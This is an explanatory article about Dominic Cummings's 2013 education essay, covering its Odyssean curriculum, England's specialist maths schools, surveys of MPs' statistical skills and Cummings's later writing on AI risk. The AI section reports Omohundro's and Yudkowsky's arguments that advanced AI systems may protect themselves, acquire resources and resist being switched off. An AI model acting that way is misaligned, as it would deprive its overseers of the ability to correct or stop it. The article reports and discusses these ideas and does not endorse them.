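# Dominic Cummings's 2013 essay "Some thoughts on education and political priorities" and its treatment of AI

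## The essay and the education it proposes

"Some thoughts on education and political priorities" is a long essay by Dominic Cummings, a British political strategist. He wrote it in August 2013, while he was special adviser (a political appointee outside the permanent civil service) to Michael Gove, then education secretary. Cummings proposes a course of study that combines mathematics and science with history and the arts. He also surveys technical frontiers, including machine intelligence (his usual term for artificial intelligence), and argues that the people who govern Britain lack the training to understand them. The essay drew a burst of press attention in October 2013. Readers returned to it after Cummings directed the campaign to leave the European Union in 2016, and again when he became Boris Johnson's chief adviser in 2019.

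### Authorship, release and length

According to Kernohan's *The education policy odyssey of Dominic Cummings*, Cummings formally joined Gove's department in 2011, after the prime minister's office had at first blocked his appointment. He left late in 2013, saying he wanted to run a free school, a new state-funded school outside local authority control. Free schools were among the main policies of Gove's tenure.

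The essay became public when the Guardian published it on the evening of 11 October 2013, as Channel 4 News reported the next day in *Gove adviser* (2013). Accounts differ on how the newspaper got it. Crosswaite and Asbury (2016) describe a leaked essay, and Kernohan describes a leaked draft. A post on the University of Bath's blogs calls the release an "engineered leak", which implies that somebody on Cummings's side wanted the essay out. *Boris's Brain*, in City Journal, says Cummings published it himself in 2013. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Guardian hosted a copy and Cummings also put the essay on his own blog. But none of them offers evidence of who gave the file to the newspaper, so "engineered" is probably an informed guess.

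Bald (2013), in *The impulsiveness of Dominic Cummings*, gives the essay's length as 237 A4 pages. Channel 4's "250-page" looks like a rounded figure for the same document. A member of the public who commented under the Bath post put the main text at 133 pages, which leaves more than a hundred for the endnotes.

Cummings said the essay was for people aged 15 to 25 and anyone who wanted a more ambitious education for them, though the Bath post treats it as parting advice to a minister. He called the paper "very crude", the work of someone with no relevant expertise outside politics, and "a bad version of something I wish I had been given aged 15". Government advisers rarely write reading courses for teenagers, and the double audience explains some of the essay's oddity. It combines advice on how to run a civil service with introductions to topics in mathematics and computing.

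### From Gell-Mann's term to seven fields

Cummings took the word "Odyssean" from Murray Gell-Mann, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist and author of *The Quark and the Jaguar*. According to Jules Evans's post *Where are the ethics in Cummings' Odyssean education?* on his blog, Philosophy for Life, Gell-Mann meant a way of thinking that combines Apollonian reasoning with Dionysian intuition. Cummings used the word to name a curriculum. In the essay's summary, which the blog Isegoria reproduces, an Odyssean education combines mathematics and the natural sciences, the social sciences, and the humanities and arts into "crude, trans-disciplinary, integrative thinking".

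The word "crude" is deliberate, since nobody can master all of these subjects and Cummings does not ask anyone to. He wants people who know enough about several large problems to see how one affects another, and he calls them synthesisers. The course would start from the problems and bring in the disciplines as they become useful. He sketched seven fields to give it some structure and attached goals to each.

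| Field | Goals |
|---|---|
| Maths and complexity | Solve the Millennium Problems, seven mathematical problems that carry prizes set in 2000; predict complex networks better |
| Energy and space | Make cheap energy available everywhere; open space to science and commerce |
| Physics and computation | Explore beyond the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces; develop better materials and computers, digital fabrication and quantum computation |
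| Biological engineering | Understand the biological basis of personality and cognition; develop personalised medicine and computational and synthetic biology |
| Mind and machine | Build quantitative models of the mind; find applications for machine intelligence |
| The scientific method, education, training and decisions | Build online tools that direct scientists' attention to where it is worth most; personalise education and test it scientifically; find training that measurably improves decisions |
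| Political economy, philosophy and avoiding catastrophes | Replace failed economic ideas and traditional political philosophies; create new institutions, including a new kind of civil service, decentralised health services, a British version of the US defence research agency DARPA, and a non-military version of Talpiot, Israel's scheme for training gifted recruits in science |

These goals are a way to choose topics for the course. A topic belongs if it helps a student understand why one of the goals is hard to achieve. The goals themselves are for a civilisation, so an examiner could not mark a sixth-former against them.

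*Dominic Cummings an Odyssean Education review* criticised the essay for giving climate change little space but space exploration three full pages, and for leaving voting and democracy out of the seventh field. A commenter replied that Cummings had offered some prerequisites of a good education, not a complete list, and that it was perverse to fault him for gaps when most educations leave out probability, forecasting and decisions under risk. The reply is fair in general, since any sketch omits something, but less convincing on democracy. Cummings included new political institutions among the goals of the seventh field, and how citizens choose and remove the people who run institutions is part of that subject.

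The training should produce five abilities. Synthesisers would have a rough but useful grasp of how the biggest challenges connect, and would make better decisions and adapt quickly when those decisions fail. Cummings also asks for "a cool Thucydidean courage to face reality", including one's own errors and motives. Thucydides was the Athenian general who wrote the history of the war his city lost. Synthesisers should think about institutions in evolutionary terms, as things that improve through variation and selection, rather than imagining, as people usually do, a chief who designs everything from above. Finally, they should be able to build institutions that behave like an immune system, which copes with unforeseen diseases because many parts respond locally and keep what works. Cummings thought that governments facing unpredictable disasters needed the same kind of resilience.

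### Courses and tools

The practical proposals are more modest than the goals. Cummings wanted to combine the best of the humanities with existing courses that teach science to people who will not become scientists. He named the Big History Project, which covers human history together with the history of the universe, and "Physics for Future Presidents", a course at the University of California, Berkeley. He also named a mathematical equivalent that the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers was planning. He wanted students to learn coding, practice managing complex projects, and use modern tools such as agent-based models as well.

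An agent-based model is a computer simulation of a population of individuals, called agents, who each follow a few rules of behaviour. The agents interact over many rounds, and the modeller looks at the pattern that forms across the whole population. In a well-known example from the economist Thomas Schelling, a town has two kinds of household. Each household stays where it is if, say, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves. These moves usually produce a segregated town, even though no household's rule requires one.

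Agent-based models probably appealed to Cummings because his subject is systems in which feedback between many parts produces results that nobody intended. A simulation lets a student or a minister watch that happen, then change a rule to see what follows. But the modeller chooses the rules, and quite different rules can reproduce the same past yet give different predictions about the effect of a new policy. Cummings lists agent-based models among the tools that "measurably improve decisions", but whether a given model does so has to be checked against real outcomes.

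At university level, Cummings mainly criticised Oxford's degree in philosophy, politics and economics (PPE), which many British politicians have taken. In Bald's summary, PPE gives future members of parliament a smattering of philosophy and too little mathematics for the problems they will face. Cummings suggested that universities develop alternatives, such as a degree in Ancient and Modern History, Physics for Future Presidents, and Programming. Its graduates would know Thucydides and statistical modelling, would have read Dostoevsky, and would do well in the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research programme in which volunteers forecast world events and are scored for accuracy.

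Cummings studied Ancient and Modern History at Oxford, and it is one of the three parts of the degree he proposes. This gives some force to Kernohan's jibe that the whole thesis is that people should study what Cummings thinks important, and could then be as clever as he is. But history students aren't taught the other two parts, which fits Cummings's remark about the book he wished someone had handed him at 15.

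The essay also makes recommendations for schools and universities in general. Thompson (2013), in *Dominic Cummings's Thoughts on Education and Political Priorities*, a favourable summary, takes the main demand to be randomised trials of teaching methods, along with more school days, higher targets, and judging schools by how far their pupils progress from where they started. Cummings also wanted all undergraduates to take some science and mathematics. He thought poorly of lectures, and he expected online courses to eliminate many weaker degrees, whose students, he wrote, "would be better off in jobs or work-based training". Much of this does not depend on the Odyssean idea, so a reader could accept randomised trials in schools without having any interest in synthesisers.

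### The mathematics schools

One part of the programme already had a policy behind it. Andrei Kolmogorov, a leading twentieth-century mathematician, started a network of specialist mathematics and physics schools in the Soviet Union. Cummings wrote that reading about them had partly prompted the essay: "we need some schools like that… what would the pupils study?" The seven fields began, at least in part, as an answer to that question.

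In a note, Cummings drew three lessons from the Soviet experience. The schools must select pupils very carefully, for instance by watching them at a summer school. They need complete freedom over what they teach and how they test it; Kolmogorov's pupils learned set theory and topology, and the school at Novosibirsk used the physicist Richard Feynman's university lectures as its textbook. Ideally, the schools should also be part of university life, with academics doing some of the teaching. Cummings named Grigori Perelman as one of the network's former pupils. Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, one of the seven Millennium Problems.

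Dracup, in *Specialist maths schools, again*, dates the first announcement of England's specialist maths schools to 2011, two years before the essay, and describes the model as a university-sponsored free school for 16- to 19-year-olds. The first two opened in 2014, at Exeter and at King's College London. Tes, in *A-level results*, called them Russian-inspired and named Gove among the people who conceived them. Cummings also wrote in his note that the Soviet schools had given him the idea of copying them in England.

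Only two maths schools had opened by 2018, although inspectors had rated both outstanding and both had more applicants than places. Schools Week, in *The idea is totally solid, it just works*, attributed the slow growth to the universities. Oxford, Warwick, Bath and University College London all stayed out, and Nottingham cited the "huge commitment" involved. Liverpool opened the third school in 2020. Nine are now open, according to the University of Cambridge, in *New study shows University Maths Schools transform opportunities for young people*. The education minister Josh MacAlister (2026), in the parliamentary answer *Mathematics*, said in March that the government would open two more, in Durham and Nottingham.

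Across the network, the average A-level grade in 2025 was an A, and more than 70% of entries earned an A or A*, the two highest grades, as U-Maths reported in *2025 A Level Results*. Results vary widely between schools. At Imperial College London's school, 65.5% of entries earned an A*, compared with 30.4% at Leeds. In 2026, 72% of entries in mathematics, further mathematics and physics at King's Maths School earned an A*.

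Raw grades are a poor measure of a school that picks its pupils for mathematical talent, so two other measures are more useful. King's reports that its pupils score two-fifths of a grade per entry higher than national data would predict. The Cambridge report finds that maths school pupils get the top grades in mathematics more often than matched peers elsewhere, and more often go on to the most selective universities for science. Matching cannot fully remove the differences between teenagers who apply to a specialist school and those who do not, but the gap in outcomes suggests that the schools have a real effect.

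It is less clear how far this supports Cummings's larger proposal. Like the Soviet schools, the English schools select their pupils and have links to universities, but they lack the Soviet schools' freedom over testing because their pupils sit the same national examinations as everyone else. They have shown that able young mathematicians do better at mathematics when they study it together under specialist teachers. Nobody has run a comparable trial of Cummings's synthesis, in which the same pupils would also read Thucydides and learn to manage a project.

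### How many pupils could follow it?

Cummings wanted "a substantial fraction of teenagers, students and adults" to understand something of the biggest problems and to be able to act on them. Some of the essay's first readers online asked how large a fraction he had in mind. One thought 5% was feasible, compared with under 1% at the time. The same reader expected the plan to fail at 20%, because a systems thinking course that a pupil at the 80th percentile could cope with would have lost most of its content. The reader added that the essay's own evidence concerns far rarer children. Cummings cites American summer programmes in which pupils who are one in 200 for their age learn a full high-school course in three weeks, and pupils who are one in 10,000 learn at least twice as much.

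Others thought this too strict. One replied that "substantial" need only mean an amount that matters. The present number is close to zero, which is surely too low, and nobody can name the right one because nobody has done the research. Even one in 200 would be 75,000 pupils across American high schools. Another reader pointed to the words "something of", which set a lower bar than mastery. Cummings had complained that asking what proportion of children at a given level of ability could master integration with a great teacher gets only blank looks. He proposed erring on the side of ambition until somebody finds out.

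In the exchange about integration, one participant observed that a conscientious pupil can memorise the rule for integrating a power of *x*, apply it correctly and pass without knowing why it works. If so, how many people can learn something depends on what the examiner counts as learning it, and a course in "integrative thinking" is harder to examine than one in calculus.

Cummings conflates two aims, and separating them resolves much of the disagreement. The first is to teach courses like Physics for Future Presidents, which is for students who will never be physicists. A course of that kind could plausibly reach a large share of a year group. The second is to train synthesisers who can redesign institutions, which is a programme for a few. The mathematics schools, which give a sense of the second programme's scale, have a combined capacity of about 820. Even if every place went to a new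 pupil each year, they would take little more than one in a thousand of England's 16-year-olds. The evidence about gifted children is relevant to the small programme but hardly to the large one, for which Cummings has an aspiration and a call for research.

### Where ethics comes in

Evans liked the idea of a broader education and thought that Cummings had delivered half of it. In Philosophy for Life, he complained that the scheme is Apollonian throughout, and that all seven sets of goals are technical problems one would give to a supercomputer. He found no place in it for wonder, play or tragedy as reasons to learn, and no mention of British strength in theatre, film and music. His more serious objection was that the essay doesn't explain what education is for. Cummings rejects explaining things by their purpose, a habit he traces to Plato and Aristotle, and concedes that science has produced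 no rational basis for morality. Evans concluded that the scheme would run well but have nothing to direct it.

Cummings wants more from leaders than computer-like reasoning. They should be able to "feel" Kipling's novel *Kim* and be honest about their own motives, which is a moral quality. He hoped this education would help Britain find its post-imperial role as "the school of the world", and beyond that he wanted to protect a fragile civilisation from disasters that could kill billions.

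But two governments that both want to avoid catastrophe may still disagree about how much liberty to give up to do so, or about who should bear the burden. The seven fields include no sustained treatment of how to argue about such questions. The novels and histories are on the reading list to form a leader's judgement, and they don't add problems of their own to the course as physics and biology do. The Bath post makes a similar criticism, though it praises the essay's range. It describes the treatment of political philosophy as cursory and the essay's real focus as narrower than the plan: mathematics and computer science, evolutionary biology, and military strategy.

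## What the essay says about AI and catastrophic risks

In 2013 Cummings treated AI mainly as a scientific frontier. In the essay's summary, which Isegoria reproduces, he lists "machine intelligence applications" alongside quantitative models of the mind as goals. The dangers to civilisation he describes there are war, manipulation and incompetent government. He does not include AI among them or mention that people might lose control of it. The summary is only a few paragraphs long and the essay is 237 pages, so these omissions are better evidence of what Cummings thought important than of everything he discussed.

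### Machine intelligence as a goal

One early reader mentioned AI as one of the essay's many subjects. In *Interesting critique of British education*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the reader, who was halfway through the essay, called it a kind of guidebook to the 21st century. The reader wrote that it covered chaotic systems, modern materials, "quantum computing and advances in AI", genetic sequencing, and research on biases in human judgement.

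Thompson listed some of the thinkers behind the essay. The list presents Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who helped lay the foundations of computing, as forerunners of living researchers such as Stephen Hsu, a physicist who studies the genetics of intelligence, and Alex Wissner-Gross. Wissner-Gross, also a physicist, had proposed earlier in 2013 that intelligent behaviour can arise when a system acts to keep as many futures as possible open to it. These thinkers would interest someone who wants to know what intelligence is, whether in a brain or a machine, and Cummings treated the two as a single field.

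One use Cummings expected for AI was in government. Neary (2020) reports that he wanted to model institutions on the immune system, with separate units making fast decisions "enhanced by machine intelligence". Neary's article, *Odyssean Education Plays the Coronavirus*, is hostile and argues for what its author calls communist science. In these institutions, AI would be part of the defence against disasters. However, an immune system copes with new diseases partly because its cells differ from one another. If every unit relied on the same software, they could all make the same mistake at once.

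### Brains and computers

The essay also compares the brain with the computer. The review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, called this a false equivalence. The reviewer said that Cummings had compared the number of neurons in a brain with the processing power of computers, in a field that "still has many deep uncertainties".

Estimating the processing speed of a human brain from its roughly 86 billion neurons requires an assumption about how much computing each neuron does. A common method multiplies the number of neurons by the number of connections each one has and the number of signals that cross a connection every second. With 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, 10<sup>4</sup> connections each and 10 signals a second, this gives 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, if one signal counts as one operation. A simulation that follows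 the electrical currents inside each neuron needs far more.

Cummings later showed how wide the range is in *On the referendum #31*, a 2019 blog post. He quoted a set of estimates with a median of 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, and others near 10<sup>25</sup>, about ten million times higher. He added that many experts thought the median could easily be a thousand times too low. He also wrote that computation had become about ten times cheaper every five years since the 1940s. At that rate, it would take 35 years to get from the lower figure to the higher one at the same price.

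A commenter under the review replied that the neuron passage was a side point. The commenter had checked every mention of "neuron" in the essay and wasn't sure that any of them led to a false conclusion. This is a good defence of the essay's case for a new kind of education, which doesn't depend on how fast the brain computes. It would not defend a forecast of when machines will match people if that forecast were based on a count of neurons.

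### How politics could kill billions

In the essay's summary, Cummings describes a catastrophe that people bring on themselves. He writes that for six million years politics has meant holding one's own group together to dominate or destroy its neighbours in the competition for scarce resources. Science and markets have now given people much more powerful tools for doing this. Some cause physical destruction, while others are "information operations", which manipulate what large numbers of people feel and believe. Cummings thinks the best educated are sometimes especially easy to manipulate. Modern societies are also fragile, because they are complex systems in which one failure sets off others. He concludes that if politics carries on as before, it "could kill billions". He worries most about leaders who dream of military glory, and quotes Abraham Lincoln's description of it as a rainbow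 "that rises in showers of blood".

The argument is strongest on the danger of more powerful technology. A quarrel between nuclear powers is clearly more dangerous than one between bands with spears, with or without a theory of human evolution. The evolutionary part is weaker, partly because Cummings describes elsewhere in the same summary a partial transition from small, violent tribes to large societies in which strangers trade under a common law. If people with the same evolved nature managed that, then institutions matter a great deal, and tribal politics is less fixed by evolution than his reference to six million years suggests.

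Some of Isegoria's readers drew the opposite conclusion. One called the scheme utopian, arguing that education can't remove political behavior that evolution has hardwired. But Cummings has a more limited aim. He calls disasters "inevitable" and wants institutions that give people a better chance to avoid some, survive others and limit the damage. Another reader thought humans are bad at running anything large and wanted small teams that form for one mission and then dissolve, citing the peopling of the Arctic as proof that small groups can do great things. This was meant as an objection to Cummings, but he came to admire similar teams.

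The summary presents biology as a promising field whose goals include personalised medicine and synthetic biology. According to Neary, Cummings also recognises that science could release a deadly threat "by accident or design", such as a pandemic. Neary complains that Cummings looks for threats outside society when capitalism is already the catastrophe. This misses what is distinctive in the summary, where the main threat is the habits of the people in charge of society. Neary is more convincing in saying that Cummings has little to say about money as a form of power, since a theory of why leaders compete for resources should cover who owns those resources.

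Cummings concedes that "the spread of knowledge and education is itself a danger". A person who understands synthetic biology, computing and persuasion is better able both to prevent an attack and to carry one out, and his course would deliberately train such people. Its safeguards are the historical reading and the demand that students face their own motives, but he offers no evidence that either makes a clever person less dangerous.

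### Algorithms, climate and voting

The Effective Altruism Forum reviewer was concerned with other kinds of harm. The reviewer wrote that the essay does not discuss how advancing technology affects society, or algorithms that lock in biases and discriminate against women, and that it contains little about people's lived experience. The first criticism is too broad, because even the essay's summary covers technology that disrupts institutions and helps some people manipulate others. But the dangers in the summary threaten whole states and civilisations, and it does not discuss cases such as a biased program rejecting a woman's job application.

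The commenter thought the standard unfair, arguing that it would be "churlish" to complain that a personal essay on the links between climate change, poverty and discrimination left out technological risk. The reviewer answered that Cummings had promised a sketch of what an education should cover. The reviewer argued that a guide to the world's most important problems would be poor if it left out global poverty, and that the same test should apply to Cummings.

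On climate change, the reviewer found that carbon emissions get little attention in the discussion of energy, while heatwaves, floods and food shortages get none. The commenter replied that the essay does engage with climate change. A third reader made the sharper criticism that Cummings acknowledges the problem but then leaves it out of his other proposals. If that is right, the essay falls short of its own standard, since a synthesiser is supposed to notice how a problem in one field changes the answers in another.

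In the exchange about democracy, the reviewer found voting mentioned only in a section on decision-making and in an endnote, and incidental in both places. The reviewer also saw a tension between Cummings's admiration for big government projects and his silence on how the public's needs should direct them. The commenter answered that much of the essay is about improving democratic institutions through better thinking about risk, forecasting and complex systems. Better forecasts would help any government, but they would not settle how much risk the public is willing to bear, which is a large part of what a government has to decide about dangers on this scale.

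### From drone swarms to the alignment problem

Within a year of the essay, Cummings was writing about machines as weapons. In the summer of 2014 he went to Sci Foo, an invitation-only science conference at Google's headquarters in California, and afterwards wrote a post whose title mentions machine intelligence, neural networks and autonomous drone swarms bombing Parliament. A commenter on Isegoria links to the post.

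By 2019 the dangers of AI had become a main subject for Cummings. In *On the referendum #31* he connects military AI, nuclear weapons, government purchasing and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. He describes himself as "extremely non-expert but interested". He links the topics by claiming that governments usually have more trouble changing how they manage things than acquiring new technology. For example, Britain and France knew after the First World War that tanks were possible, but German officers worked out how to use them at speed.

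His modern example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video with AI. It began with six people, none of them an expert in AI. They recruited specialists from companies and universities, had people label more than 150,000 images by hand, and tested early versions with the analysts who would use the system. Intelligence analysts were using the first algorithms on missions against the Islamic State just over six months after the project started. The normal purchasing process takes years and passes the work from one office to the next, so the software can be obsolete when it arrives. Cummings draws his facts from an enthusiastic article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They show that a small team can deliver quickly, but fast delivery doesn't show how often the algorithms were wrong.

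Cummings fears the same speed when the weapons are cheap. He quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, on inch-wide quadcopters that each carry a gram or two of explosive. About three million would fit in one lorry trailer, so three lorries could bring some ten million to a city. Russell says only 5 or 10% would have to find a target, which is at least half a million people. In 2013 Cummings had feared leaders with armies, but three people could write the program and launch this attack.

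*On the referendum #31* uses nuclear weapons to test how well governments handle a danger they already understand, and Cummings thinks they have failed. American and Russian missiles remain ready to launch on warning of an attack, and the warning systems have produced false alarms, including one set off by a bear. He argues that the world has escaped accidental war several times because somebody refused to act or didn't pass on a warning. AI would make such crises faster and more confusing. He also asks why anyone would trust leaders with a new technology when they give so little attention to the safety of nuclear weapons. The comparison supports his point about neglect, but it is less useful as a guide to AI accidents because a warhead doesn't pursue goals of its own.

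That difference is the main change from the 2013 summary. Cummings now takes seriously the alignment problem of ensuring that a system more intelligent than people acts in their interests. He opens with a warning from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that rational systems, whatever their purpose, tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevent it. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher, on the difficulty of building an off switch that the system lets people press, doesn't press itself, and keeps when it rewrites its own code. Cummings writes that a nuclear war could kill most people, but a badly aligned AGI might destroy everything on earth and eventually beyond it.

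He expects governments to race towards it all the same. An analysis he cites estimated that a country might spend at most $200 billion on a single AI experiment, based on the roughly 1% of American GDP that the Manhattan Project spent building the first atomic bomb. Cummings objected that money had never limited the Manhattan Project. He proposed a ceiling at least five to eight times higher, or $1 trillion or more, based on the defence budget at the height of the Cold War. The comparison is loose, because a defence budget pays for an entire military, and companies have since paid for most of the growth in AI computing. But he was right that the cost of a past project is a poor guide to what people will spend on something they think they must not lose.

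*On the referendum #31* then describes a dilemma between secrecy and openness that Cummings does not resolve. Secret, centralised systems have a bad record. He assumes that China and Russia have already hacked the leading AI laboratories, so a dangerous breakthrough would leak almost at once. Geneticists such as George Church and Kevin Esvelt want their own field to be more open, because small teams working in secret cannot hear from the people who could warn them. These points favour openness, but open systems become secure through trial and error, and with AGI, as Yudkowsky puts it, "you have to get it right on the first try".

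The dilemma between openness and secrecy is real but less strict than Cummings suggests, because a laboratory can publish its safety methods and let outsiders examine its plans without releasing the system itself. Cummings comes close to this position when he approves of OpenAI's decision to hold back the full version of a language model in 2019. He also notes that a determined person could rebuild the model for about $100,000, so holding it back did little more than delay others.

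His remedy also changed. In 2013 he hoped that better education would limit the harm leaders do, but by 2019 he found it "hard to be optimistic about the technical people educating the political people". He proposed instead an alliance of technical experts, political renegades and the general public to surround the insiders, and a new global institution to replace the United Nations in this role. The change makes sense if the danger is close, because a 15-year-old who starts an Odyssean course will not be running a government for decades. He also now listed disastrous climate change beside nuclear, biological and AI risks.

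In a more recent profile, quoted in LinkMachineGo's *The latest from Dominic Cummings bunker* (2025), Cummings compares the present with the 1840s, when capitalism, technology and ideology were all in crisis. He said the revolutions in AI and "biological engineering" (the name of one of his seven fields from 2013) were about to "smash into all our lives". The comparison suggests social upheaval more than extinction, but a few lines in a profile are not enough to show that he had changed his mind about the alignment problem.

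### The Riemann hypothesis

The first goal in Cummings's first field, maths and complexity, was to solve the Millennium Problems. Six of the seven were open when he wrote. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of those six.

Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function in 1859. For any number *s* greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> and so on, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, every point where the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lies on the line where the real part of *s* is one half. These points govern how the prime numbers are spread out. If they all lie on the line, the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of *x*.

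Cummings had picked a good target, but in the summary he put it in a different field from machine intelligence. In the field on scientific method, he hoped to speed up research through better coordination among people. He wanted online tools for this, an idea of the physicist Michael Nielsen, whose favourite example was the Polymath Project of 2009. Timothy Gowers invited anyone to work on a mathematical problem on his blog, and the participants solved it within weeks. The essay mainly argues that important connections run between fields, but its summary doesn't connect machine intelligence with mathematics, which the 2026 proof brought together.

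By 2019 Cummings was closer to seeing how soon AGI might arrive. In *On the referendum #31* he remarked that a DeepMind system had surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go after about a day of training. He still cited two physicists, whom he counted among the cleverest people he had ever spoken to, who thought that AGI would need dozens of Nobel-worthy ideas and was more likely 50 to 80 years away than 20. He also cited Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had given even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and said that he could not judge between the experts. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis came only seven years later. It does not amount to AGI, but it counts against the physicists' longer timescale.

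## Why the essay says politics cannot cope

The dangers that worried Cummings in 2013 seemed worse to him because he did not trust the people who had to manage them. His case against those people starts with his claim, in the essay's summary, that nobody can search through all the possibilities in a complex system and that "unfathomable and unintended consequences dominate".

In one example from his own department, ministers used to rank English secondary schools by the share of pupils who got a grade C or above in at least five GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. Although no minister had asked them to, many schools responded by giving extra teaching to pupils on the border between C and D and less attention to pupils well above or below it.

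Cummings thinks such mistakes are now more dangerous, because technology has given leaders far more power to do damage while their understanding has fallen behind. In the summary on Isegoria, he writes that "our ancestor chiefs understood bows, horses, and agriculture". He says today's chiefs, and the journalists who are supposed to check them, generally don't understand the modern equivalents, and that the chiefs often have less management experience than their predecessors.

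Merrick (2025), in *The rage of Dominic Cummings*, describes a later version of the argument, in which leaders with Stone Age instincts and an education from before the 19th century try to control 21st-century technology through 20th-century bureaucracies. In a crisis, they sit round a table much as the cabinet did in 1914. Cummings regularly gives the example that, before the First World War, the prime minister and the military command met only once to discuss what Britain's guarantee to Belgium would involve. This is a good example of negligence, but it doesn't show that leaders need mathematical training, since they could have met again without it.

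### How few people learn the mathematics

Cummings says that fewer than 10% of each year's school leavers in England have formal training in exponential functions, the normal distribution and conditional probability, and that fewer than 1% are well educated in how mathematics describes nature. Only a small part of that smaller group goes on to study complex systems across several disciplines, and he writes that these people have "approximately zero overlap with powerful decision-makers".

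He chose topics that matter in government. Exponential functions describe anything that grows by a constant proportion, such as an epidemic in its first weeks. If cases double every three days, they rise about a thousandfold in a month, and a government that waits until the hospitals are half full has three days before they are full. The normal distribution, or bell curve, describes how measurements such as height cluster around an average. Conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another, such as that a patient is ill given a positive test.

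The 10% figure is probably out of date. Since 2017 every A-level mathematics course in England has included the normal distribution and conditional probability, and well over a tenth of each year group now takes the subject. The 1% figure is harder to check because no exam tests whether somebody is "well educated" in Cummings's sense.

Zero overlap could also arise by chance. If 1% of adults belonged to his last group and prime ministers picked their colleagues at random, a cabinet of 22 would contain none of them about four times in five. Real cabinets are not picked at random, and they draw heavily on universities that also train many scientists, so one might expect a few. But the percentages alone can't show that politics drives such people away.

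### Two heads in a row

Cummings's evidence about members of parliament (MPs) is that 60% of them could not work out the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses, according to Bald's account of the essay. The answer is 1/4, because two tosses can fall in four equally likely ways and only one of them is heads both times.

The figure comes from a survey that the polling company Ipsos carried out in November and December 2011. According to Ipsos's *Use of data and statistics*, interviewers put the question to 97 MPs face to face. Two in five answered correctly, and the most common answer was 50%. Cummings therefore had the figure right, but his summary that "few MPs can answer even simple probability questions" overstates it, because 40% is more than a few. The survey gives more support to his claim about their confidence, since 77% of the MPs said they were confident with numbers.

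Ipsos had also asked 1,028 members of the public in 2010, and only 30% got it right, which is not much better than guessing. According to Masters in *Behind the numbers*, interviewers in 2011 offered MPs a choice of 15%, 25%, 40%, 50% and 75%, so someone picking at random would be right a fifth of the time.

The Royal Statistical Society repeated the question with 101 MPs in the winter of 2021–22, and 52% answered correctly. Masters, one of the society's statistical ambassadors, calculated that the true change since 2011 could be anything from a fall of one percentage point to a rise of 24, so an improvement is likely but not certain. A second *Behind the numbers* piece by Masters describes a survey of 2,001 adults at about the same time, in which only 25% answered correctly, about half the proportion of MPs.

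The results by party are a reason not to read too much into the coin question. In 2011, according to Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, 47% of Conservative MPs and 77% of Labour MPs gave a wrong answer. Ten years later the gap had nearly closed, with 50% of Conservatives and 53% of Labour MPs correct. If the question measured judgement about technology, the Conservatives would have had a large advantage in 2011 and lost it within a decade, which is hard to believe. The Royal Statistical Society, in *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs*, also reports that 68% of MPs first elected between 2001 and 2009 were right, against 38% of those elected in 2019. MPs may learn from experience, but the groups are so small that chance could account for part of the difference.

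A harder question from the same survey is closer to the decisions ministers take. A test for a virus gives a false positive to one uninfected person in 1,000. If you test positive, what is the chance you have the virus? The answer depends on how common the virus is and how many infections the test misses. Suppose it misses none and 100,000 people take it. If one in 1,000 is infected, the test finds 100 real cases and about 100 false ones, so a positive result means a 50% chance of infection. If one in 50 is infected, it finds 2,000 real cases and 98 false ones, so the chance is about 95%.

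Only 16% of MPs saw that they needed more information, almost the same as the 15% of the public who did, even though MPs had just spent nearly two years voting on pandemic rules. This result supports Cummings better than the coin question does, because the mistake could lead directly to a bad policy on testing. Ministers can ask a statistician, but a short quiz can't measure whether they know when to ask or whether they listen to an answer they dislike.

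### What institutions reward

Cummings expects that they often won't listen. He writes that political institutions have formal goals that their management could not possibly achieve. They also promote people for skill in "chimp politics", his name for the struggle over rank within a group, and pass over those who can simplify, focus and admit errors. He adds that bureaucracies behave "as if designed" to spare senior people from facing reality and discussing hard choices, in a passage quoted in *A Modern Utopian* (Dublin Review of Books, 2020).

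In a passage quoted by Channel 4 News, Cummings says new recruits can either copy "the patterns set by middle-aged mediocrities", which includes not challenging the boss's mistakes, or soon find themselves "despised and unemployed". He concludes that the public is too trusting of institutions that are unfit to control so much, rather than too cynical about politics.

If Cummings is right about this, his educational programme cannot work by itself, because the institutions would reject the people it trains. It also needs new institutions, and the essay proposes several.

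### The institutions he wanted

One was a non-military version of Talpiot, a scheme for which the Israeli armed forces select a few dozen gifted school leavers a year. They take a demanding science degree alongside military training, then work in research and development for several years. They learn early what the users of a technology need. A civilian version could bring young scientists into government before they settled into careers elsewhere, but Cummings's summary only names the idea and gives no details.

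His plans for the civil service were more radical. He wanted the Department for Education to do little beyond checking accounts and due diligence, and to let others run schools, the curriculum, exams and teacher training. The Dublin Review of Books reports that he has also argued for replacing elected ministers with chief executives chosen by the prime minister, much as American presidents choose their cabinets.

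Cummings hoped that a national purpose would hold all this together. The American statesman Dean Acheson had quipped that Britain lost an empire without finding a role. Cummings proposed a role for Britain as the school of the world, leading in education and science, an idea he took from Pericles, who called Athens "the school of Greece". He thought a party that made this its mission would attract different people and set different priorities. This is his most interesting suggestion about how political change might begin, but he introduces it with "who knows what would happen" and leaves open why a party would choose a mission whose benefits arrive several elections later.

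### From a British DARPA to ARIA

His proposal for a British DARPA went furthest. The American agency hires programme managers for a few years, gives them money and a difficult technical goal, and lets them drop projects that aren't working. Its early successes include the network that became the internet. According to *Cummings*, a post on the blog Memex, he puzzled new colleagues in Downing Street with the slogan "Get Brexit done, then Arpa", using the agency's original name.

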